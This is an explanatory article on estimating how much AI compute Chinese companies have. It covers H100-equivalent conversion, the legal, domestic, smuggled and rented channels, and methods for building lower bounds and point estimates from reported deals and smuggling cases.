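# Lower bounds and point estimates of Chinese AI compute from partial public reports

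## What counts as Chinese AI compute, and who reports it

AI compute is the processing capacity of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China, and supporters and critics of that policy both want to know how much compute Chinese companies have despite the restrictions. Nobody publishes a reliable total. Analysts estimate it from company accounts, court cases, news reports and satellite images, and their estimates depend a good deal on how they treat missing data.

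The research group Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), collected public allegations that people had diverted chips to China in breach of US rules. Through the end of 2025, the chips in these cases were equivalent to about 282,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used American AI chip. Epoch AI's best guess at the true quantity over the same period was 660,000, with 90 percent confidence that it lay between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The 282,000 counts only what prosecutors and journalists reported, while the best guess also includes an estimate of the smuggling they missed and a discount for allegations that may be wrong.

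### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

An AI chip performs enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Some chips do this many times faster than others, so a bare count is of little use. Analysts therefore convert each chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) has the usual formula:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

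"8-bit" refers to a number format that uses eight binary digits per number and that AI developers use heavily. "Dense" means that the rating excludes the speed-up some chips get by skipping zeros. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds.

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion of these operations per second. It rates the H20, a slowed-down chip that it designed for the Chinese market, at 296 trillion, which makes one H20 worth just under 0.15 H100e. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimates that China bought 1,495,352 H20s, or 223,658 H100e. (Nobody counted to the last chip. The digits come out of a model that divides revenue by price, and "1.5 million" would do.) At the other end of the scale, ChinaTalk counts Nvidia's newer B200 as about 2.5 H100e. Its figures for some other chips show how far counts and capacity can diverge:

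| Chip | Estimated number China acquired | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 197,789 | 62,363 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,423 | 116,423 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 | 0.15 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,523 | 0.66 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 201,798 | 0.34 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 498,971 | 0.77 |

H20s outnumber Huawei's 910Cs by more than two to one, and supply less than half as much compute.

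Some analysts now use a newer Nvidia chip, the B300, as their unit. The think tank Institute for Progress did so in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Nvidia rates a standalone B300 at about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which is 2.27 times the H100's 1,979 trillion. Most buyers get the chip inside a larger system called the GB300, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia rates each chip in that system about 10 percent higher, which raises the ratio to roughly 2.5. One B300-equivalent (B300e) is therefore worth 2.3 to 2.5 H100e, or about fifteen H20s. The choice of number format matters more than whether the B300 is standalone or in a GB300. A B300 runs three times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, while the H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic. For chips produced in 2026, the Institute for Progress put the American advantage over China at 21 to 49 times if there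 were no exports or smuggling. The spread comes entirely from whether it used 8-bit or 4-bit speeds for Nvidia's newest generation.

An H100e figure leaves out several things that matter to chip users, including memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* defines this as the maximum rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its compute units. According to the Institute for Progress, the bottleneck is usually processing power when training a model and memory bandwidth when running one. Nvidia cut the H20's processing power severely to comply with US rules but gave it plenty of bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running models. If that is right, the table undervalues the H20 for this purpose by a factor of nearly seven.

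The H100e measure also leaves out networking and software. The H800 is an H100 with slower connections to other chips, which is a handicap in a large training cluster, but it still counts as a full H100e. The Institute for Progress describes the software for Huawei's chips as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, and says that Chinese developers train their models overwhelmingly on American hardware. The 910C's value of 0.77 H100e is based on Huawei's rated speed, and its working speed is probably lower. H100e understates the H20's value for running models and probably overstates the 910C's value for training them, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

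### Owned, installed or used

"China's compute" can mean the capacity that Chinese firms own, the capacity located in China, or the capacity that Chinese firms can use anywhere. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, rents a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor from the American cloud company Oracle. If the cluster contained 100,000 B300s, a round number chosen for illustration, its capacity would be at least 227,000 H100e, about as much as all the H20s that China ever bought. A tally of what Chinese firms own should exclude the cluster because Oracle owns it, and a tally of what is installed in China should exclude it because it is in Malaysia. A tally of what Chinese firms use should include all of it.

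Published estimates differ in what they count, and readers can easily mistake this for a disagreement about facts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk concludes that China has access to about an eighth. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e includes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and the rented chips make up more than a third of it. Epoch AI's figure excludes both smuggled and rented chips. Leaving out smuggled chips makes it somewhat low even as a measure of ownership, since a smuggled chip in a Chinese data centre presumably has a Chinese owner. Location data is the best starting point for estimating installed compute. Epoch AI also maintains a database that uses customs and production records to estimate which countries the chips are in.

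Estimates also cover different periods. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 H100e were smuggled during 2025 and about 660,000 in total through the end of that year. Comparing one country's yearly additions with another's running total makes no sense. A running total of purchases can also overstate the stock of working chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips last three to six years, but ChinaTalk's count includes A100s, which Nvidia began selling in 2020, and does not subtract chips that have burned out. This makes little difference so far, because all the A100s together are about 2 percent of ChinaTalk's total. It will matter more as the large purchases of 2023 and 2024 age.

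### Four channels

Chinese companies get compute by importing chips legally, buying chips from Chinese designers, buying smuggled chips, and renting chips in other companies' data centres, which analysts call remote access. The mix has shifted as US export rules have changed.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips, including the A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower networking kept them within the limits until the department tightened the rules in October 2023. The H20 followed in February 2024. Commerce imposed a licence requirement on it in April 2025 and relented in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 the news site Semafor reported that Washington would allow exports of the H200, a much stronger chip. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, mentions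 reports of a cap of 75,000 chips per customer. Renting chips remained generally legal until a US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recorded in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

**Legal imports** are the best documented, because the sellers are listed companies that report to shareholders. Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI hardware every quarter, and its executives comment on which products are selling and how much went to China. Journalists and analysts supply prices. For example, Reuters cited analysts who thought Nvidia had shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for over $12 billion, or about $12,000 each. Epoch AI divides revenue by prices like these to estimate chip counts. ChinaTalk is more confident in its figure for legal imports than in any other part of its total.

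Nvidia's accounts do not show where its chips physically went because, as the technology news site Notebookcheck pointed out, the company now sorts revenue by the customer's billing address. Customs statistics can fill some of the gap. In the quarter to April 2025, they showed about $5.33 billion of imports into Malaysia, mostly from Nvidia, equal to about an eighth of Nvidia's sales. Import figures alone cannot show whether the chips stayed in Malaysia.

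**Domestic chips** are harder to estimate, mainly because of Huawei, the largest Chinese designer. Epoch AI has to combine outside analysts' estimates of Huawei's volumes. The annual report of Cambricon, a smaller rival, gives the number of units made and sold, but only as one total across all product lines. Several other designers plan to go public, and ChinaTalk expects their prospectuses to contain better shipment figures. At the bottom of the market, firms such as Tsingmicro and Sunrise have each shipped at least 10,000 chips, but ChinaTalk left these chips out because it could not find their specifications.

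Some chips are also hard to classify as domestic or foreign. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* describes how Huawei used shell companies to buy over two million chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of US controls. An analyst could reasonably count the resulting processors under either domestic chips or smuggling, as long as they are not counted under both.

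Some evidence covers the AI hardware running in China, regardless of who made it. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to estimate that it has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI hardware. Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted known computing clusters and warned that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are best read as lower bounds. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, a petaflop being a thousand trillion operations per second. The reader's comment did not give the number format, and the figure is not much use without it, because it would equal about 800,000 H100e if the speaker meant 8-bit operations and 1.6 million if the speaker meant 16-bit.

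**Smuggled chips** leave traces mainly when something goes wrong for the smugglers. The largest case in Epoch AI's database is based on an indictment in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, but explicitly state only that $510 million worth reached China. Reporters have also been able to find sellers inside China, where selling these chips is legal and distributors want customers. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), written for the research organisation C4ADS, draws on searches of Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate registers.

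Epoch AI's second-largest case rests on chips that seem to be missing. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the difference as 50,000 allegedly diverted chips, or about 111,000 H100e. Together with Supermicro, that makes up almost nine-tenths of the 282,000. The chips that Nvidia did find may belong in another channel, because *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed sells remote access to Chinese companies.

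**Remote access** is the least documented channel. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and when ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers, none would say. The available sources are journalism, press releases, earnings calls and the tender documents in which buyers invite bids, and they reveal scattered deals of very different sizes. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) in Indonesia. It also cites a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. The INF Tech deal amounts to perhaps 6,000 H100e and the Tencent deal to nearly 40,000. King uses reports like these to estimate a total of about 670,000 H100e.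 Her upper limit is 9 million, which includes everything that cloud companies might have available to rent.

### Floors, central estimates and coverage

Adding up all the figures in public reports gives a reported sum. A floor, or lower bound, is a figure that the true total cannot be below, provided that certain conditions hold. The reported sum is a floor if, chiefly, the reported chips exist, belong in the total and appear in it once. Otherwise the sum could exceed the true total, even if some chips go unreported. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the Trainium chips in Amazon's large data centres as a "robust floor" on the number of Trainium chips in existence.

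The 282,000 H100e of allegedly smuggled chips do not meet that standard. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI calls the sum "neither a ceiling nor a floor". It adds that the true total is almost certainly higher than 300,000. This claim relies on a judgement that undetected smuggling outweighs false allegations, which is probably correct but does not follow from the sum.

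A central estimate, or point estimate, is a single best guess at the true total, including the unreported part. Analysts usually get it from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median result becomes the central estimate, and the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles becomes the 90 percent interval. The low end of an interval is not a floor, even when the two numbers are close. Epoch AI's interval for smuggling starts at 290,000, so under its model there is a 5 percent chance that the total is lower. This is slightly inconsistent with the claim that the total is "almost certainly" above 300,000.

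Analysts turn a reported sum into a central estimate by dividing it by the coverage rate, the share of the true total that public reports have captured. They call this the detection rate when the trade is illegal. Nobody can observe the rate without already knowing the total, and small differences in the assumed rate have large effects on the estimate. Epoch AI's median for smuggling is 25 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 10 to 80 percent. Each correctly reported chip represents 1.25 chips in China at a rate of 80 percent, four at 25 percent, and ten at 10 percent.

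## How to build a floor from reported figures

An analyst who wants only a minimum doesn't need a coverage rate. Unreported chips can only add to the total, so the total can't be smaller than the number already found. Most of the work is checking that the reported chips are real and were running on the right date, and that no chips are counted twice.

### The subset argument

Suppose that Chinese companies have compute in N places, and that x₁, x₂, …, x_N are the true amounts in H100e. The true total is

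T = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N

Let S be the set of places that journalists, courts or analysts have reported on. The compute everywhere else is T minus the sum of the xᵢ in S, and it cannot be less than zero. Therefore

sum of xᵢ over S ≤ T

This holds for any S, however unrepresentative. A floor therefore needs no correction for reporters' tendency to find large deals, listed companies and careless smugglers, although anyone who extrapolates from their findings has to correct for it.

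Analysts never see the xᵢ, though. They see reported figures, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the sum of those is a floor if five conditions hold:

1. Each report is true or understates the amount, so that rᵢ ≤ xᵢ.
2. No chip appears in more than one entry.
3. Every entry belongs to the quantity that the analyst set out to measure.
4. The chips are in place, and the Chinese user has access to them, on the stated date.
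5. The conversion into H100e does not inflate the amount.

Strictly speaking, this is more than the inequality requires. Write R for the reported sum, U for the compute that nobody reported, and E for the net error from false reports, duplicates, unbuilt clusters and so on. Then

R = T − U + E

and R stays at or below T as long as E is no larger than U. The five conditions guarantee that E is zero or negative, so the analyst need not know anything about U. Someone who cannot meet the conditions can still argue that the errors are smaller than the unreported amount. Epoch AI, in *Chip smuggling*, does this when it puts the smuggled total above 300,000 H100e.

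The argument also works only for amounts that cannot be negative, such as a country's stock of chips or its purchases in a given year. The net change in its stock can be negative, because old chips fail and rental contracts end. A list of purchases therefore sets a minimum for what the country bought that year, but not for how much its stock grew.

Each weak report that an analyst adds to the list raises the sum but makes it less safe as a minimum. If ten independent reports each have a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent. The size of the reports matters even more than their number, because understatements elsewhere in the list can easily make up for a false report of 2,000 chips but are unlikely to make up for one of 250,000.

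### Keeping the log

In practice, the analyst keeps a log with one row per report and works through it in roughly this order:

1. Write down the quantity and the date. For overseas rentals, the quantity could be the compute outside China that Chinese companies were renting on 22 May 2026.
2. Enter each report with its user, provider, site, chip model, number of chips, status and original source.
3. Where a report gives a range, take the low end. "Over 2,000" becomes 2,000.
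4. Convert to H100e at the lowest defensible ratio.
5. Merge rows that describe the same chips.
6. Grade the evidence.
7. Add up each grade separately.

The original source should have its own column because outlets often repeat one another's news about chips. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes a plan for ByteDance to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a local cloud operator, Aolani. It credits Tom's Hardware, whose *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* credits the *Wall Street Journal*. A careless reader could count the same cluster three times, or treat one newspaper story as independently confirmed by three outlets.

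The example that follows uses four simple grades. Grade A means somebody has documented a Chinese company as the user or paying customer. Grade B means a signed contract with a provider that has chips of the right kind. Grade C means the chips are running but the Chinese user is inferred, and grade D covers plans and forecasts. Only grade A is safe for a strict floor. Grade B is usually safe some months after signing, once the provider has had time to install the hardware.

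### King's floor for overseas rentals

Overseas rentals are a hard test for this method because they are the least documented channel. King published her estimate of about 670,000 H100e on 22 May and presents it as a lower bound. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese AI companies rent chips abroad.

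King also writes that the actual number is probably around 670,000, "if reports are accurate". A minimum can also be a best guess only if nearly every rental has been reported, which is unlikely. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal in which the British cloud company Nscale supplied more than 2,000 B200s in Norway to Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance. Spring accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, so the rental was well under way when King wrote, four months before Morales's article appeared. Nscale had not mentioned ByteDance directly in the filings for its US stock-market listing, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

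Three deals add up to about King's figure of 670,000 H100e. Tencent's contract for 15,000 B200s comes to 37,500 H100e at 2.5 per chip, and the roughly 2,300 Blackwells that INF Tech was using in Indonesia come to 5,750. One forecast put the cluster that ByteDance rents from Oracle in and around Johor, Malaysia, at about 250,000 B300e by the summer of 2026, or 625,000 H100e. The total is 668,250. The match could be a coincidence, since other combinations of deals would also give about 670,000, but it is close enough to suggest that King's figure includes the ByteDance cluster. Her remark that China "is renting, or will be renting" a lot of compute in Malaysia also supports this.

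The cluster in Johor accounts for 94 percent of the sum, which would be 43,000 without it. The figure for that cluster is a forecast, so the floor is about as reliable as that forecast.

The forecast comes from Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball's *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (2025), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They wrote in June 2025 that what they believed to be the largest cluster shared by ByteDance and Oracle would reach 600 to 700 megawatts within a year, and possibly 2 gigawatts by 2028. They know the industry well and had satellite pictures and a model of the data-centre market, but the site was still under construction.

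Converting the megawatts into chips does not seem to have overstated the count by much. The forecast of 625,000 H100e implies between 890 and 1,040 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI's figures for a Johor campus that uses the same generation of chips imply about 1,300 for its newest buildings, so 600 megawatts could in principle hold nearly 780,000 H100e. Converting B300e into H100e leaves more room for error. A strict floor should use 2.27 H100e per Blackwell chip, the lower of the two common ratios. At that ratio, the three deals total 607,000 H100e and no longer reach 670,000.

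### Counting only what is running

To replace the forecast with existing capacity, an analyst needs evidence from the sites. Epoch AI publishes timelines for individual data centres. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports and other public sources, examines satellite images and any permits or company disclosures, and then uses models to estimate power and compute.

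Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) covers a campus in Johor Bahru that may be the forecast cluster, or part of it. The largest customer of DayOne, a data-centre developer, is ByteDance by committed power, and the second largest is Oracle, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. But Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* reports that ByteDance and Oracle are also building elsewhere in Johor, at Sedenak Tech Park in Kulai. An analyst should log Nusajaya as a separate site and note that it may overlap with the forecast cluster.

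The campus had 50 megawatts of power for computing hardware at the end of 2024, enough for 34,000 H100e. By 22 January 2026 it had 240 megawatts and 282,000 H100e. (The smuggling allegations coincidentally add up to the same number.) In early April the last four buildings looked mostly complete, with some construction continuing at the edges. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and three more to bring them to full capacity, so it lists the campus at 584,000 H100e from 2 October.

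On the date of King's post, Nusajaya had 282,000 H100e running, 45 percent of the amount forecast for the shared cluster. It had 240 megawatts against a forecast of at least 600. The forecasters did better on DayOne's business as a whole. They expected it to have more than a gigawatt of committed power by mid-2026, half of it operational, and DayOne reported 390 megawatts in service in Johor alone at the end of January.

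Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) lists another Oracle-owned site nearby, on the Indonesian island of Batam, and puts it at 84,000 H100e. A video DayOne posted in April 2026 is unusually direct evidence that the site is running, because it shows cooling fans turning on all three buildings. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say it is widely believed that ByteDance gets most of Oracle's AI capacity in Southeast Asia.

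The log for 22 May 2026 then looks like this, with every Blackwell chip converted at 2.27:

| User | Provider or site | Reported amount | Status | Grade | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Data centre in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | In use in November 2025 | A | 5,200 |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | Over 2,000 B200s | Paying customer in 2025 | A | 4,500 |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | Contract, December 2025 | B | 34,000 |
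| Probably ByteDance | Oracle, Batam | 72 megawatts | Running | C | 84,000 |
| Probably ByteDance | DayOne Nusajaya, Johor | 240 megawatts | Running | C | 282,000 |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | Planned | D | 82,000 |
| ByteDance | Oracle, in and around Johor | 600 to 700 megawatts | Forecast for mid-2026 | D | 568,000 |

Grade A comes to just under 10,000 H100e. Adding Tencent's contract brings the sum to about 44,000, and there is decent evidence for including it. Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI chips* describes the provider, Datasection, as having B200s and B300s in several facilities, mainly in Japan and Australia. However, it is unconfirmed that all 15,000 chips were running for Tencent by May. Even the Grade A total rests on the assumption that INF Tech and ByteDance kept their rentals after the last documented date, which seems likely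 for deals of this size.

With grade C included, the sum rises to 410,000 H100e. There is little doubt that the buildings in Johor and Batam are full of expensive hardware, but it is less certain who uses it. There is a fairly good argument that ByteDance uses most of it. ByteDance and Oracle were DayOne's two biggest customers, so the chips at Nusajaya probably serve one of them, and Oracle is thought to rent most of its capacity in the region to ByteDance. If "most" means just over half of each site, the two campuses add 183,000 H100e, for a total of 227,000. But Oracle could fill Batam with other customers and still give ByteDance most of its capacity across the region. DayOne was also about to sign another large Western customer in 2025.

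Another problem is that Epoch AI's figures for the two campuses are central estimates. They come from a model that estimates each campus's power from its cooling equipment, then its number of chips from its power, and they are as likely to be too high as too low. A floor would also have to use the low end of the model's error range.

The public evidence for May 2026 supports a floor of about 10,000 H100e, or 44,000 if you trust the Tencent contract. King's 670,000 may be closer to the truth than either. Epoch AI's estimates for Nusajaya and Batam alone total 668,000 by October, and if Chinese companies used all of it, they had passed her figure by then. Her figure would then be a decent forecast for the autumn, but the evidence for May doesn't support it as a minimum.

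### Other ways to overshoot

Counting plans as chips is the most serious mistake in the rental data, and usually the easiest to spot. Reports of plans use the future tense and give a contract value or a number of megawatts, with no sign of a paying customer. Headlines often drop the future tense. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* story of December 2026 in which Tencent "will access" 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) adds that the agreements are at different stages. Until someone establishes which have started, the $3 billion belongs in grade D. It may also include the chips in Norway, which are already in the log.

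**Landlords and tenants.** A large cluster usually involves a company that owns the building, a company that owns the chips and a company that uses them. Each may announce the same capacity to its own investors. At Batam, DayOne owns the building, Oracle owns the chips, and ByteDance is probably the user. DayOne first described its customer there only as a "leading global tech company", and the connection with Oracle emerged from later reports. An analyst who logged 72 megawatts for each company would count the same 84,000 H100e three times, for a total of 252,000.

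These duplicates have similar amounts, dates and locations but different company names. Sorting the log by site catches most of them. If two entries might describe the same cluster, a floor should include only the larger one. This can leave out real chips, but it avoids counting any twice. The two Oracle entries in the table need the same treatment as Nusajaya and Batam. The forecast cluster may include either campus, so adding all three entries could count up to 366,000 H100e twice.

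Journalists often learn what a deal is worth but not how many chips it covers, and a chip count calculated from the value will be wrong if the assumed price is wrong. In *ByteDance plans to sidestep U.S. sanctions by renting Nvidia GPUs*, Tom's Hardware divided a reported 2025 budget of $7 billion by $1.30, its estimate of the hourly price of an H100, and by the number of hours in a year, to get 614,682 H100s. The site itself doubted that so many were available to rent in Asia and the Middle East. At $2.60 an hour, the same budget would pay for half as many. A budget is also not evidence that the company spent the money.

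The length of the contract matters as much as the price. Tencent's deal works out at $80,000 per chip, which would be about $3.04 an hour over three years of continuous use, or about $1.83 over five. Tan mentions that Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years, so the longer period is plausible. At Tencent's price per chip, Nscale's $3 billion would pay for 37,500 chips. Ignoring the contract length and dividing the $3 billion by the cost of a single year at $1.30 an hour would give about 263,000 chips, seven times as many.

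A suspiciously exact chip count is a common sign of this error, because it usually comes from dividing a total value by an assumed price. The analyst can catch the worst cases by comparing the implied price per chip with that of a deal whose value and chip count are both public. For a floor, the analyst should assume the highest plausible price, since it gives the fewest chips. Smuggled hardware can sell for far more than the official price. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported in November that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million. Dividing black-market spending by Nvidia's normal prices would therefore overstate the number of chips.

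Retired chips appear in a log as old models with no recent sign of use, such as the A100s in ChinaTalk's count. A cautious floor for the current stock would leave out any chip more than three years old, the low end of Epoch AI's range for chip lifetimes, unless there is recent evidence that it is still running.

Rentals can end much sooner. Asia Times recounts a *Wall Street Journal* report from June 2025 about four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre to process it. If each server held eight chips, as is common, that was about 2,400 chips. A count of what Chinese companies used during 2025 should include these chips, but a count for May 2026 should include them only if there is evidence that the engineers, or another Chinese customer, still had them.

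The date matters even more for counts after November 2026, when the US rule on remote access took effect. Downing also reported that Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to have at least 51 percent non-Chinese business. Some of the rentals in the table may have shrunk or ended as a result. An analyst who wants a floor for December 2026 would have to check each rental again rather than just add the latest deals to the May total.

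### A tally from records

Most of the rental evidence is journalism that relies on unnamed sources, but C4ADS worked from documents. Kondi's report for the organisation gives one count of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes, and another of shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that the institutions procured at least 56 restricted chips between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026, worth 11,942,350 renminbi ($1.7 million). That is about $30,000 per chip, a believable price for this kind of hardware. C4ADS also found 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of about $13.4 million.

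Kondi writes that the findings "almost certainly understate the true volume of diverted chips", and the method supports her claim. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents, and it examined purchases over only a short period. Sellers often hid the chips inside large orders of many products, so some probably escaped notice. These errors all make the count too low, so it can serve as a floor.

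C4ADS's published sample entries show why somebody still has to read each record. One is a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards. C4ADS marks it as not yet awarded, so the university had not bought anything yet. A count of chips built for AI would also exclude the gaming cards. An order from Peking University's health science centre includes a Quantum-2 switch, which is subject to export controls but only connects chips and adds no H100e. Minzu University bought a facial recognition server, for which C4ADS gives no chip model. The simplest entry is four A100s, or about 1.3 H100e, for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute.

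A floor should use only the shipments, the larger of the two counts, because adding the purchases could count some chips twice. The counts overlap in the second half of 2025, and a chip that crossed from Malaysia to Hong Kong in August could have reached a university through a reseller in October. Without serial numbers, this can't be ruled out. At $30,000 per chip, $13.4 million would buy about 440 chips. Even if all of them were H100s, the floor would be 440 H100e, less than 0.2% of the smuggling that prosecutors and journalists have alleged.

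## How to estimate what was not reported

A lower bound counts only reported chips. To estimate the total, an analyst also has to estimate how many chips went unreported. That estimate could come from a guess about how much of the trade becomes public, a guess about the size of the market, or a calculation from the supply of a part every chip needs. Analysts have used all three methods to estimate chip smuggling and Huawei's production, and they have published enough detail for an outsider to redo most of the arithmetic.

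### Scaling up the known cases

The simplest method takes the reported sum, removes the part that is probably wrong, and divides by the coverage rate:

estimated total = reported sum × accuracy ÷ coverage rate

Accuracy is the share of the reported compute that reached China. Suppose news reports describe 50,000 smuggled H100e, accuracy is 80 percent, and reporters learn of a quarter of all smuggled compute. The estimate of total smuggled compute is then 50,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or 160,000 H100e.

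Epoch AI's smuggling study of April 2026 starts from twelve cases that total about 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case covers roughly 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, and comes to 141,000 H100e. The 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed come to 111,000 H100e, because about four-fifths of them were B200s. Aperia, a cloud company in Singapore, is third with 10,000 chips. The other nine cases add about 20,000 H100e, and the smallest involves one college student and six A100s, worth 1.9 H100e.

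Under the formula, a reported sum like this is a minimum if accuracy is higher than the coverage rate, but an overestimate if accuracy is lower. Epoch AI's median for accuracy is 80 percent, and the top of its range for the detection rate is also 80 percent. If both figures were right, the false allegations and the undetected smuggling would cancel out, and the estimate would again be 282,000. If the allegations were slightly less accurate, the estimate would be lower. This is why Epoch AI calls the sum "neither a ceiling nor a floor".

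The choice of detection rate moves the answer by a factor of eight:

| Detection rate | Estimate if every allegation is true (H100e) | Estimate at 80 percent accuracy (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 352,500 | 282,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 376,000 |
| 25% | 1,128,000 | 902,000 |
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 2,256,000 |

Epoch AI's median estimate from these cases is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. This is lower than its median detection rate of 25 percent would imply on its own, mostly because Epoch AI discounts the two big cases. It assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion of hardware in the Supermicro case reached China, because that case rests on an indictment. The Megaspeed case rests on a newspaper investigation, which is weaker evidence, so Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of the missing chips did.

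The assumption about Supermicro seems fair because US prosecutors wrote that the front company could not store or use so many servers and sent most of them on to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds that a Bangkok firm reportedly received the hardware, which would have needed more than 100 of Thailand's few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity.

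Taking the middle of each range leaves 106,000 H100e from Supermicro and 56,000 from Megaspeed. Adding the smaller cases brings the total to about 191,000. Multiplying by the general 80 percent accuracy gives 153,000, and dividing that by the 25 percent detection rate gives about 610,000. The remaining gap to 530,000 probably comes from the shapes of the distributions, which midpoints ignore. Working backwards, a total of 530,000 at the same detection rate implies that about 132,000 H100e of the alleged compute is real, or just under half.

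Epoch AI's Monte Carlo simulation draws random values instead of using midpoints. One run might draw a detection rate of 30 percent, an accuracy of 75 percent, and shares of 72 percent for the Supermicro hardware and 40 percent for the missing Megaspeed chips. The discounted cases then come to 176,000 H100e. Multiplying by the accuracy gives 132,000, and dividing that by the detection rate gives a total of 440,000. With a detection rate of 15 percent and the other values unchanged, the total would be 880,000.

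### Where the detection rate comes from

Epoch AI based its detection rate on those of other hidden activities, mainly tax evasion, which it estimates is detected 25 percent of the time, and corporate fraud, at 33 percent. It considers drug smuggling a worse comparison. Once investigators identify a chip smuggler, they can uncover many old shipments by going through years of orders and invoices.

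That is a decent argument for a higher rate than for drugs, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the rate is 15 percent or 50. There is also evidence for a low rate. Grunewald and Fist (2025) count just six US export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Journalists have found many of the cases, and they look for good stories rather than a representative sample.

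Epoch AI's study is also inconsistent about the detection rate. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, while a note on the model's inputs gives 10 to 60 percent, with a median of 24.5. The note is probably closer to what the model used. Analysts often draw such inputs from a lognormal distribution, whose median is the square root of the two ends of the range multiplied together. That is 24.5 for 10 and 60, matching the note, but 28 for 10 and 80. The top of the range matters because it determines how low the total can go. If 132,000 H100e of the alleged compute is real, the total would be about 220,000 at a detection rate of 60 percent and 165,000 at 80 percent.

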